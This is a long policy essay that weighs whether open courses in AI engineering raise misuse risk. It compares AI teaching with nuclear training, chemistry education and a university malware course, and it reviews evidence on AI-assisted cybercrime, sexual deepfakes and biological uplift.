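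Supporters of open courses apply this reasoning to teaching. They argue that more people can look for flaws if more people know how to recognize them. The University of Calgary defended a course in writing malware on similar grounds. Some supporters go further and say that open study produces more defenders than attackers. Hall and colleagues don't count either group, and they write about the openness of systems rather than courses. Howard comes closer to this claim in the 2023 essay, arguing that most people will use powerful models to create and to protect.

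Howard's claim is almost certainly right about the numbers if "attackers" means people who want to do harm. But most students who mean no harm aren't defenders either. Suppose that, of 100,000 students, 200 go on to fight fraud and one commits it. The 200 may be unable to help the victims if there is no remedy for the fraudster's method.

Defenders also have to act in time. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly. This is why researchers who find a flaw usually tell the developer before they tell the public. According to the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI #191*, a leak in October 2026 revealed a critical flaw in PHP, a language that many websites run on, a day before the fix was ready. Website owners knew about the danger but couldn't yet install the fix. Some kinds of AI misuse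 may never have a fix.

### When shared knowledge favours attackers

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. They thought AI researchers had taken their answer from computer security without checking that it applied to AI. A software patch is often quick to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. By contrast, when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system.

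Their framework covers only deliberate misuse and its prevention. It leaves out capability acceleration and the general benefits of openness, such as economic growth. The table applies each factor to an open course in fine-tuning open-weight models. "Favourable" means the answer counts in favour of teaching.

| Factor | Question | A course on fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers** | | |
| Independent discovery | Could attackers work it out themselves? | Favourable for states and skilled criminals, less so for beginners |
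| Sharing | Would attackers pass it on to each other? | Favourable: one of them can share a finished model, and the rest need no course |
| Publication by others | Would someone else publish it anyway? | Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this factor |
| Receptiveness | Will attackers find it and understand it? | Unfavourable: a good course is easy to find and follow |
| Sufficiency | Does it supply everything an attack needs? | Mixed: it can be enough to change a model, but doesn't supply victims or stolen accounts |
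| Transferability | Can attackers reuse defensive knowledge? | Unfavourable: the method that trains a model to refuse can also train it to comply |
| **Defenders** | | |
| Existing knowledge | Do defenders already know the method and the danger? | Mixed: large technology firms do, but a small hospital may not |
| Ability to use it | Can defenders understand and apply it? | Favourable: the course teaches them as well, and many have employers who will pay for the work |
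| Resources | How many more people will look for solutions? | Uncertain: it depends on how many students go into defence |
| Effective solutions | Does a good defence exist? | Mixed: companies can filter scam emails, but nobody can recall a downloaded model |
| Spreading the solution | Can defenders put it in place cheaply? | Favourable if one platform can act for everyone, unfavourable if millions of people must change their habits |

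The size of the possible harm then magnifies the result in either direction.

Sharing knowledge helps most when people are skilled enough to use it but couldn't have worked it out alone, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". For a fine-tuning course, these are people who can program but would get stuck if they had only a manual. The zone has been shrinking for years, partly because of Howard. In September 2023, he published a free 90-minute video for programmers that ended with a fine-tuning demonstration, as Willison recorded. Six months later, his team released software for fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a desktop computer with two gaming graphics cards. Another introductory course now adds little for people who can use the video and software, though it may still help someone who needs a teacher to answer questions.

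Shevlane and Dafoe would object to that last calculation. They want researchers to ignore what others have published or soon will, and ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. Otherwise each researcher can justify publishing by pointing to the others. But a teacher who wants to predict the marginal effect of one course has to consider where else students could learn the material. The field-wide test is more useful for setting norms. Few people would want every teacher to stop explaining fine-tuning, since hospitals, schools and safety researchers all have good uses for it, but many would want every teacher to leave out a recipe for removing a model's refusals.

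Shevlane and Dafoe are pessimistic mainly because solutions to AI misuse can be hard to find. They give the example of criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People treat a familiar voice as proof of identity, and no software update can change that. Detection might help, but it could require monitoring everyone's calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. The developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, found that articles their detector missed at first were harder to catch afterwards, unless they retrained the detector on many of them.

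Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases. Courses are probably somewhat safer. An introductory course mostly repeats known ideas, so it is less likely than a research paper to give attackers an idea they lacked, and it can reach defenders who never read research. A course loses this advantage if it gives students a finished tool for abuse.

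Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, make a similar distinction in robotics: they would keep educational material open but consider asking people to identify themselves and state their purpose before downloading high-risk code. They take the danger seriously, noting that Ukrainian drone makers use Betaflight, a free flight-control program, in attack drones, and that the Islamic State group has misused free drone software. They also want teachers to discuss misuse within technical lessons, because students may see a separate ethics class as unrelated to engineering. It is uncertain how much such lessons change what engineers later do.

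## What nuclear, chemistry and malware teaching show

For generations, universities have taught subjects with deadly uses, and people have argued about it for nearly as long. The history of nuclear engineering, chemistry and computer security shows what governments chose to control and how hard it is to trace harm back to teaching, but it can't establish what effects AI courses have.

### Foreign students of nuclear engineering

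In the 1950s the United States began sharing civilian nuclear technology with other countries under the Atoms for Peace programme, and thousands of foreigners came to America to train. In 1977, three years after India tested a nuclear device, two House subcommittee chairmen asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, whether this training was helping other countries develop nuclear weapons.

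The result was GAO's *Difficulties in Determining If Nuclear Training of Foreigners Contributes to Weapons Proliferation* (1979). The auditors interviewed 36 foreign researchers at three national laboratories. They also read 160 course descriptions from four universities, talked to teachers and students, questioned companies, and reviewed the training records of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites.

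Auditors found 3,087 courses in nuclear science and engineering at 190 American institutions, all apparently open to foreigners. Of 160 course descriptions, only eight mentioned the fuel technologies that worried the auditors most. Teachers said they taught principles and left out the hands-on techniques. One compared the subject to petroleum refining, since students can learn how a refinery works without being able to run one. In autumn 1977, foreigners made up 35% of doctoral students in the field. At three of the universities, 48 of the 145 foreign graduate students came from Iran, but the government kept no national count by country.

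GAO concluded that the contribution of this training to proliferation "cannot be accurately quantified", because nobody could know what the students intended or what their governments wanted, and nobody had the data or methods to measure the risk. That doesn't mean the training was harmless. The auditors couldn't produce an estimate even though they could question laboratories, firms and the students themselves. Estimating the risk from a free online course would be harder, because it has a million learners, most of them known only by an email address.

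The auditors had very little information about what students did afterwards. The IAEA supplied a sample of 23 people who had trained in the United States on its fellowships. Eighteen had gone back to their old jobs, and 16 of those said their current work was related to the training. So people do use what they learn, but the sample is tiny and includes no information about weapons.

It would also have been unclear which subjects to ban. GAO listed ten disciplines relevant to a weapons programme, including mathematics and computer science. Several professors pointed out that, by a loose enough standard, teaching reading and arithmetic in primary school also contributes to proliferation. Of roughly 1,150 people working on weapons at two American laboratories, 75 had a nuclear background, compared with 380 general physicists and 217 mechanical engineers. GAO cautioned that a country starting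 from nothing might depend more on nuclear specialists.

Closing one American course would also mostly have moved its students elsewhere. The US government had cut back its own training in 1965 because American universities were offering similar courses, and by 1977 at least 78 academic institutions abroad taught nuclear subjects. From 1977, the IAEA offered training in the most sensitive technologies only to people whose home countries accepted international inspection of the facilities that would benefit, but it did not restrict general teaching.

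### Whether nuclear help spread the bomb

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that governments signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received this help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a military threat. He included training scientists among the kinds of help that raise the risk, although many people consider such training harmless.

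In an earlier version of the analysis, his 2008 dissertation *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann added up the agreements that entitled each country to nuclear technology, materials or knowledge. He then tested whether countries with higher totals started work on weapons earlier, after allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances. An agreement to supply a reactor adds one to the total, as does an agreement to share knowledge, so the total doesn't measure how many people were trained. For its claim about training, the dissertation relies on case histories, such as the Soviet Union's training of more than 300 North Korean nuclear scientists.

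Some of the link between civilian nuclear help and weapons may also come from ambitions that existed before the help. Fuhrmann found in the same dissertation that countries already pursuing weapons were more likely to receive such help, and a government that wants a bomb has reason to sign agreements and send students abroad. Any link between AI courses and misuse could have a similar explanation, because a person who already plans a fraud has more reason than most to learn about agents.

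Nicholas Miller's 2017 paper *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* reached a more reassuring result. He counted 28 countries that built or started building power reactors and never pursued nuclear weapons. Between 1954 and 2000, a country with a reactor running or under construction had a 0.51% chance per year of starting a weapons programme, against 0.20% for other countries. After Miller allowed for wealth and industrial capacity, the countries with reactors had only 40% higher odds, which he could not distinguish from no effect. Industrial capacity itself multiplied the odds by about seven. Miller acknowledged that his test has limited statistical power because so few countries start weapons programmes, so it could miss a moderate effect.

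Miller accepted that nuclear energy programmes make a country more capable of building weapons, partly because they train scientists. But he argued that they also create political obstacles to doing so. Reactors attract foreign intelligence agencies, and most countries import their reactor fuel, which other governments can cut off. He wrote that he was not testing whether nuclear know-how in general leads to weapons. He thought such a test would be nearly circular, because nobody can build a bomb without some know-how.

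Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less about teaching than their titles suggest. Fuhrmann shows that countries that received more nuclear help got further towards weapons, but does not isolate the effect of training. Miller shows that a government can gain dangerous capacity and still hold back, for reasons that have little to do with education. Those reasons don't apply well to AI courses, because a student who finishes one has no reactor that others can monitor and no fuel supply that they can cut off.

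According to Hymans (2011) in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, training scientists abroad might even set back a weapons programme. Scientists who study in other countries gain reputations and job offers. They become less willing to spend years on secret work that they can't publish, more likely to complain about bad management, and better able to leave. Yugoslavia under Josip Broz Tito received three research reactors and generous help from the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe. It worked towards nuclear weapons for at least 15 years, and Hymans argued that its scientists' foreign ties hastened the programme's collapse.

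That example covers only one country, and Hymans thought the argument best fitted badly managed programmes in smaller developing countries. China and India had enough scientists to absorb the losses. He also acknowledged the exception of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands and took nuclear secrets home to Pakistan. Something similar may hold for AI, because people who can train models have plenty of well-paid, lawful work, which should draw some of them away from crime. But a state weapons programme needs the loyalty of a large team for years, whereas someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model may be able to work alone.

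### South Africa's scientists abroad

South Africa is a less comforting case. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) described its weapons programme as a textbook example of one built from the ground up. In the 1950s the country had locally educated scientists who understood nuclear theory but had never run a nuclear programme. The government sent some of them to European and American laboratories.

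Waldo Stumpf, a former head of South Africa's Atomic Energy Board, told Carrigan that some students went overseas in the early 1960s for general postgraduate training, and that a few took posts at nuclear facilities under Atoms for Peace. Stumpf worked on a German reactor programme in Karlsruhe. Five heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one, J. W. de Villiers, later led the Atomic Energy Board. Most of this training concerned peaceful technology. South Africa began a weapons programme in the 1970s, built a small arsenal, and dismantled it in the early 1990s.

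The scientists brought home knowledge they could not have found in a library. Carrigan borrows the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. People can put explicit knowledge into words or symbols, so they can store it, copy it and send it to strangers. They usually have to pass on tacit knowledge in person because they can't put it into words or symbols.

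Iran's nuclear engineers had the materials and plenty of information but lacked practical experience, and their machines kept breaking. By trial and error, they eventually traced the fault to the way technicians handled the parts. An experienced colleague would presumably have noticed this quickly. Carrigan estimates that the mistake delayed them by weeks.

Carrigan found that almost every country that succeeded had, like South Africa, sent scientists abroad early on, brought them back, and rarely recruited foreigners. This suggests that foreign training helps, but it doesn't show that such training raises the odds of a bomb, because it leaves out the countries that trained scientists abroad and never built one. Miller's list of 28 suggests that there were many. South Africa also had its own motives for building a bomb, since by the 1970s it was increasingly isolated and feared the Cuban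 troops in neighbouring Angola. If its leaders had felt safer, the same scientists might have spent their careers on power stations.

The training probably did mean the weapons were built sooner. However, it was long, selective and hands-on, and governments paid for it to take place in working laboratories. In AI, its nearest equivalent is a job at a frontier lab or a research placement with an experienced mentor. A recorded lecture on backpropagation is much closer to the theory South Africa's scientists already knew. Carrigan recommended monitoring who trains where by having governments report it to the IAEA. That is feasible for a few hundred scientists on official placements, but not for everyone who takes an open course.

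### Chemistry and Aum Shinrikyo

Schools everywhere teach chemistry, although a chemist can do a great deal of damage. Medicine, farming and clean water depend on it, and the same reactions serve good and bad purposes. Governments have put controls on weapons, facilities and materials rather than on teaching. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires its members to declare certain facilities that handle listed chemicals and open them to inspectors. Under the treaty, whether most chemicals are allowed depends on their intended use, so a factory may use a dangerous ingredient to make dye. The European Union limits sales to the public of some chemicals that could go into homemade explosives, and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases.

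The law also restricts some kinds of teaching. In the United States, it is a federal crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to be used in a violent federal crime, or knows that the student intends to use it that way. The rule doesn't cover a chemistry teacher who explains why some compounds are unstable, because it requires both specific instructions for making a weapon and that intent or knowledge.

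The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo severely tested the arrangement. In June 1994 its members released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, killing eight people. On 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 and injuring thousands.

The cult had recruited science graduates. Its chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in organic chemistry from the University of Tsukuba, and he applied this normal scientific education in a laboratory that the cult paid for. Of all the cases in these fields, this one most strongly supports caution about teaching. Out of many thousands of ordinary chemistry graduates, one used a general education to commit murder, and no sensible change to the syllabus would have prevented it.

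But a degree gave Aum's scientists only theory and some laboratory skill, not the experience of running a production line. The cult had plenty of money, front companies to buy supplies, and a purpose-built plant, yet it failed to scale up from the laboratory to the mass production it had planned, and it had repeated accidents and leaks. The sarin used on the subway was impure and made in a hurry. Aum's attempts at biological weapons, led by a member who had done postgraduate research in virology, are not known to have killed anyone.

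The cult's work was also noticeable. Neighbours of its compound complained about fumes in the summer of 1994, and police found suspicious chemical traces nearby before the subway attack but acted too late. In April 1995 Japan passed a law against making or possessing sarin, but its universities went on teaching organic chemistry. Retraining a language model on a rented computer produces no fumes or chemical traces, so the police can't count on that kind of warning.

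### Calgary's virus-writing course

In autumn 2003, the University of Calgary in Canada offered its graduates and senior undergraduates a course called Computer Viruses and Malware. Students learned about malware, which is software written to do harm, partly by writing their own. The university promoted the course as a way to understand how criminals think, and its vice-president for external relations told Times Higher Education that it would teach security students to "dig deeper".

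Antivirus companies and professionals objected. In a joint statement reported by eWeek, two of their associations argued that nobody has to write a new virus to understand or stop viruses, since students could take apart the many that already existed. They added that a student could demonstrate how a virus enters a machine without including the code that makes it spread. Graham Cluley of the security company Sophos said there were already 80,000 viruses, and that none of his employees who had stopped malicious code had ever needed to write any. A manager at a computing firm took the other side, arguing that real virus writers had all the tools they needed and betting that a number of graduates would end up at antivirus companies.

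The industry's best argument was that if students learn just as much by analyzing old viruses, having them write new ones creates a risk for no benefit, however honest the students are. Neither side compared students taught in the two ways, so the dispute rested on professional opinion.

Calgary responded with a closed laboratory. John Aycock, who conceived and taught the course, and Ken Barker, his head of department, described its safeguards in *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory* (2004). Before anyone entered, the class spent about a tenth of the course on law and another tenth on ethics, with a guest lawyer and a guest ethicist. Students signed a contract written by the university's lawyers. They worked in pairs, and a computer would start a session only if both partners had logged in, so a student who wanted to break the rules could not do so alone.

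The room had brick walls, one alarmed door, two cameras and no network connection to the outside. Aycock and Barker based their rules of conduct on those of biohazard laboratories. Phones and disks had to stay behind a line of bright tape by the door, and Aycock deliberately left his own phone there in front of the students. Every program that could spread had to contain a mechanism to stop it from working outside the laboratory or after December 2003. When the course ended, technicians wiped the hard drives.

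Aycock and Barker conceded that they had not measured whether the non-technical safeguards worked, and that they had no reliable way to reach antivirus companies quickly if something escaped. A more basic limit is that the laboratory contained only the viruses. The code stopped working in December 2003, but the students still knew how to write more, and only the contracts, the ethics classes and their own characters influenced how they used that skill.

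In 2005 Calgary added a course on writing spam and spyware (software that secretly collects information about a computer's user). The response was warmer this time, according to EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course*. The head of one internet filtering company said it would rather hire engineers who already knew how such software works, and a representative of another compared security to chess, where players have to anticipate their opponent's next move. A researcher at a third company thought the argument was unconvincing for spamming tools and that the course would tempt students to misuse their skills.

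Nobody seems to have published a follow-up of the graduates, so we don't know who was right or how many graduates went to work in defence. There is no well-known case of a graduate spreading malware, but this is only mildly reassuring, because people who do so successfully are unlikely to reveal where they trained. In 2006 Aycock published a textbook with the same title as the course, which made much of the subject available to anyone who bought it. Universities have since become more willing to teach attack methods, and in 2012 the US National Security Agency began officially recognising degree programmes in cyber operations. This shows that employers value the skill, but not how many people have abused it.

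### How the law treats teaching

American export rules cover knowledge as well as goods. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern technology with both civilian and military uses, revealing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. This rule would make much university teaching impossible if it applied to every classroom, so the regulations exclude published information, most research that scientists intend to publish, and anything an academic institution teaches in courses listed in its catalogue or in the teaching laboratories for those courses. Separate rules for military technology exclude the general principles that schools and universities commonly teach.

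Information counts as published if the public can get it without restriction, whether on an open website or through a subscription that anyone can buy. Free lectures on fine-tuning easily qualify, and paid courses open to everyone probably do too. An engineer who explains a company's secret methods to a foreign colleague could not rely on the exclusion for published information.

The law on nuclear exports draws a similar line. A 1978 act restricts "sensitive nuclear technology", defined to exclude anything available to the public. GAO noted that this doesn't make clear whether foreign students have received an export when a seminar starts from public information and reaches an important new conclusion. The Department of Energy preferred to answer such questions case by case. An advanced AI seminar could raise the same question if governments ever restricted AI methods in this way.

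Separately, sanctions have interrupted open courses. In January 2014 Coursera, the online teaching company that Andrew Ng co-founded, blocked students in Cuba, Iran and Sudan because the US government regarded parts of its courses as services to countries under sanctions. The restriction depended on where students lived, regardless of what they studied.

Britain screens some students individually. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, many foreigners need a certificate before they can study or research certain subjects at postgraduate level. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) runs the scheme for counter-proliferation, according to its notice (FCDO, 2020). Applicants describe their course or research, earlier studies, publications and funding, and name two referees. A decision takes at least 30 working days. Citizens of 38 countries, including the United States,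 Japan and EU members, are exempt, according to the FCDO's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)*.

The scheme only partly covers AI. The rules, reproduced in Free Movement's *Immigration Rules* (2026), list artificial intelligence among the subjects that require clearance for research posts, doctorates and master's degrees by research. For taught master's degrees, only seven subjects require clearance, including physics and aeronautical engineering but not AI or computer science. Research in another field can also need clearance if it involves AI. The University of Oxford's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS)* gives medical research as an example of a project that may fall under several subject codes, all of which the university has to check.

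An Indian student therefore needs clearance for an AI doctorate in Britain but not for a taught master's. An American needs it for neither, and anyone can take a free online course without it. Nationality is a crude guide to intentions, and the scheme does nothing about British students. But treating research differently from teaching makes some sense, because doctoral students spend years working beside experienced researchers and pick up knowledge that lectures don't convey. The professors in GAO's report made the same distinction when they defended their courses.

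### How AI engineering compares

The table sets the three fields beside AI engineering. The entries are judgements and not measurements.

| Feature | Nuclear engineering | Chemistry | Malware | AI engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce materials | Weapons material is rare, and governments guard it | Governments restrict some ingredients, but many have ordinary uses | None: a cheap computer is enough | Frontier models need vast numbers of chips; fine-tuning an open-weight model needs very little |
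| Tacit knowledge | Essential, and slow to acquire | Important, above all for large-scale production | Moderate, and cheap to acquire by practice | Essential at the frontier; moderate for fine-tuning and agents |
| Ease of detection | Fairly easy if reactors are in the open, though some countries hid programmes for years | Moderate: purchases, accidents and fumes can give a project away | Hard before release, easier afterwards | Hard for a small project; easier for a huge data centre |
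| Value to defenders | High for inspectors and safety engineers | High for medicine, detection and clean-up | High, though experts dispute the value of writing new viruses | High for testing and security, but some misuse has no good fix |
| Generality | Moderate: the specialism is narrow, but it rests on general physics and engineering | Very high | Low for a course on writing viruses | Very high |

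AI engineering most resembles chemistry in its generality. Both subjects have so many good uses that restricting the basic course would do far more harm than it could prevent, so it makes sense to target particular recipes and people who show that they intend harm. Experience in all three fields also supports treating apprenticeship differently from lectures. South Africa's scientists gained most from working beside experts, and Britain starts screening AI students at about the stage when they begin to do so.

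The comparison fails on materials. American officials could be relaxed about nuclear classes because even a trained specialist can't build a bomb without material that governments guard. The need for chips similarly limits who can build frontier models, but a student who learns fine-tuning faces no comparable barrier to using an open-weight model. Whether such a student could then do serious damage is a question about present-day misuse, which the Tokyo and Pretoria cases can't settle.

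Tacit knowledge is also a weaker barrier in software. Aum's chemists worked amid leaks and accidents, and Iran's engineers lost weeks to a single mistake. A programmer who makes a mistake usually sees an error message within seconds and loses almost nothing by trying again. People can also copy finished software, unlike a batch of chemicals, so the number of people with the skill may matter less than whether any of them shares the result.

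In all these respects malware is the closest match to the misuse of AI, but it is also the field with the least evidence about former students. Governments that worried about nuclear training at least had an auditor examine it. Every case here concerns deliberate harm. A chemistry graduate who works for a paint company adds nothing to that danger, but people who fear capability acceleration also worry about AI graduates who take legitimate jobs.

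## Whether lack of skill is what limits misuse

To harm others with AI, a person needs skill, a motive, access to a suitable model, and enough time to finish before being detected. Fraud may also require stolen account details, and a biological weapon requires laboratory supplies. An AI engineering course mainly provides skill. It also makes access slightly easier, since graduates can run an open-weight model on their own computers, where the companies that watch for misuse can't see them. It doesn't provide stolen account details, and there is no obvious reason it would make anyone want to commit fraud.

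Lack of motive is enough to stop nearly everyone. "Most people don't want to do terrorism," the researcher David Manheim said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, and the few who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears that AI will make up for what they lack by making intelligence available to people who are malicious but otherwise average.

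An attack fails if any one of these things is missing, so their probabilities multiply. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a similar formula, traditional in computer security, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times impact and is therefore zero if any factor is zero. Suppose 1,000 people want to commit a certain fraud, and a course teaches the necessary skill to a tenth of those who lack it. The percentages in the table are invented, and each applies only to people who have everything to its left.

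| Situation | Access to a model | Skill | Stolen account details | Escape from detection | Frauds without the course | Frauds the course adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill is scarce | 90% | 10% | 80% | 50% | 36 | 32 |
| Skill and account details are scarce | 90% | 10% | 2% | 50% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| AI supplies the skill | 90% | 90% | 80% | 50% | 324 | 4 |

If only skill is scarce, the course nearly doubles the number of frauds. It also nearly doubles them when account details are scarce too, but that means less than one extra fraud. Where AI supplies the skill, there are nine times as many frauds before the course, and the course adds only about four. So if AI can replace human skill, courses account for a smaller share of a larger misuse problem. In real life the percentages are linked, because a good programmer may also be better at finding stolen data or hiding, so a course could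 do somewhat more damage than multiplying the percentages suggests.

### Cybercrime and fraud

Some offenders have apparently used AI in place of skill. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay. The seller charged $400 to $1,200 per package and seemed to depend on AI to develop it, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025). Anthropic also found that North Korean workers had used its AI model, Claude, to get remote jobs at technology companies by fraud. They passed technical interviews and kept the jobs, though they couldn't write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude. Lack of skill had been a real obstacle for these people, and a course might eventually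 have removed it, but AI let them get around it without one.

Guru and colleagues at Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 on the offender's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. An offender's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28) and accounted for roughly 8% of its variation. ITPro reported that the least skilled offenders used about 16 attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

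These scores measure how worrying an account looked to Anthropic, not whether the attacks worked. The company also chose only accounts with enough detail to classify, and better detection may explain part of the rise. Still, if lack of skill were what mainly held offenders back, the correlation should have been stronger.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) went further, stating that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". In one case, an activist attacked European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and ran the campaign for a month on stolen keys, the codes that let paying customers use an AI model. Stolen keys give an attacker access to a model, which a course does little to provide. However, Anthropic calls the cases in the report its most notable and novel ones, not typical ones.

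Typical offenders seem to get much less from AI. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched an archive of cybercrime forums and collected 97,895 discussion threads that touched on AI, from November 2022 to December 2025. They analysed about 3,200 of them closely, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions. Forum members who could already program saved time on ordinary coding, much as legitimate programmers do. Novices got little out of AI because they couldn't tell which part of the code was broken and didn't know how to ask for a fix. Ready-made criminal scripts suited them better.

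A lack of programming skill seldom held these forum members back. Cybercrime has become a service industry in which newcomers buy or rent what others have built, and success depends more on administration, managing customers and cashing out than on programming. Beginners also wanted the company of other members and had little interest in learning from a chatbot, and they would presumably feel the same about a recorded lecture. One member who planned to promote adult content with automated social media accounts did ask about courses, and another replied that many were outdated or overpriced. But the first member wanted to learn how to run such accounts without getting banned, which has little to do with AI engineering.

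Hughes and colleagues later added threads up to July 2026. By then, many forum members were using Claude for coding, but newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. The forums are open to anyone, so the study misses closed groups, and people with a profitable method have reason to keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues argue that a real breakthrough would have produced a visible trade in tools and guides, and they found no such trade.

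*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled trial for the UK's AI Security Institute that gives some support to both views. The researchers set 157 people cybersecurity challenges and gave half of them leading AI models. Those with AI were generally not significantly more likely to complete a whole attack, and almost nobody completed the harder ones. On the easiest, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Novices gained most at the start, and Aguirre and colleagues suggest that AI gave them basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. A good introductory course could do the same, so teaching may make people slightly more persistent even if it doesn't make them want to do harm.

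The trial ended in January 2026, and much stronger models have come out since. Refusals also slowed people down, and half of the participants with AI met at least one. Anthropic is probably right about the small group of unusually effective offenders it watched, and Hughes and colleagues are probably right about the large crowd of mediocre ones they watched. Lack of a course doesn't seem to have held back either group, since the effective offenders had Claude and the mediocre ones had scripts and rented services.

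The number of people motivated to commit crime could still grow. Since January 2026, forum members have reported falling prices for software services and a shortage of freelance work. Skilled programmers who can't find lawful work have more reason to try crime, so teaching people to code for jobs that no longer exist could be riskier than teaching them during a boom. No one has counted how many programmers have turned to crime for this reason.

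### Sexual deepfakes

Fine-tuning skill matters more for sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted publicly shared image models that users had fine-tuned to depict a particular person. Most of these users chose a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. This ordinary engineering technique has many innocent uses, such as when an artist teaches a model their own style.

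By December 2024, the model-sharing site Civitai held 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads. Only 2,804 users had uploaded them, so each uploader's models were downloaded about 5,300 times on average. One user had uploaded 975 models, and 1,397 users had uploaded one each. The remaining uploaders, about half of the total, had uploaded 96% of the models. Hawkins and colleagues also examined about 2,000 deepfake models on Civitai and another site, and found that 96% depicted women. Not all the people depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

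People may never have used many of the models to make sexual images. Only 14.5% of the models had the tag "sexy", and far fewer had an explicit tag. But Civitai prohibits sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had reason to hide what a model was for. The number of downloads doesn't measure how many images people made, and the count leaves out models that people shared privately.

Even so, a few thousand people with modest skill supplied a very large number of users who needed almost no skill. A course might therefore do more harm through one student who became a prolific supplier than through a hundred who each made one model and kept it, and no teacher could pick out the future supplier in a class of 100,000.

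Such a person could have learned elsewhere, since Hawkins and colleagues found scores of tutorials on this kind of fine-tuning. Another model of a film star would also add little harm if several already existed. The new supplier would do more harm by taking requests for pictures of classmates or colleagues whom nobody else had targeted. Hughes and colleagues found a seller doing something close to this in 2023, who charged $1 each for fake nude pictures of any woman. The seller had built the system that made them with three partners.

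Hughes and colleagues interpret these paid services as a sign that safeguards on mainstream tools were holding unskilled people back. In early 2026, those safeguards failed on Grok, an image generator built into the social network X, and people with no training used it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. When a popular product allows this, people don't need to know how to fine-tune a model, and the company's choices affect misuse far more than anything a course teaches.

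### Biological harm

An AI engineering course could add to biological risk mainly by helping someone get more out of an AI system that can provide the relevant knowledge, since the course itself doesn't teach how to grow cells. The added risk therefore depends partly on how much such systems help people who have never worked in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, held in summer 2025 at Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts. In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet. The rest could also use leading AI models, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the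 core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, though chance could explain the gap. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, a hindrance, to 2.62, a large benefit. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

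Everyone in the trial had four hours of training in using AI, yet those who were given AI still didn't do much better than those without it. Earlier experience with AI made no detectable difference to how much it helped, although the researchers could check this only for the cell-growing task. So there is no sign that a longer course on AI would have helped the novices succeed, but the trial wasn't designed to test this.

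Novices gain more from AI when the work is done on a computer than when it is done in a laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, suggests that people untrained in biology often lack skill rather than knowledge, which is a likely reason for the difference. Weapons programmes in earlier decades had the same problem with tacit knowledge.

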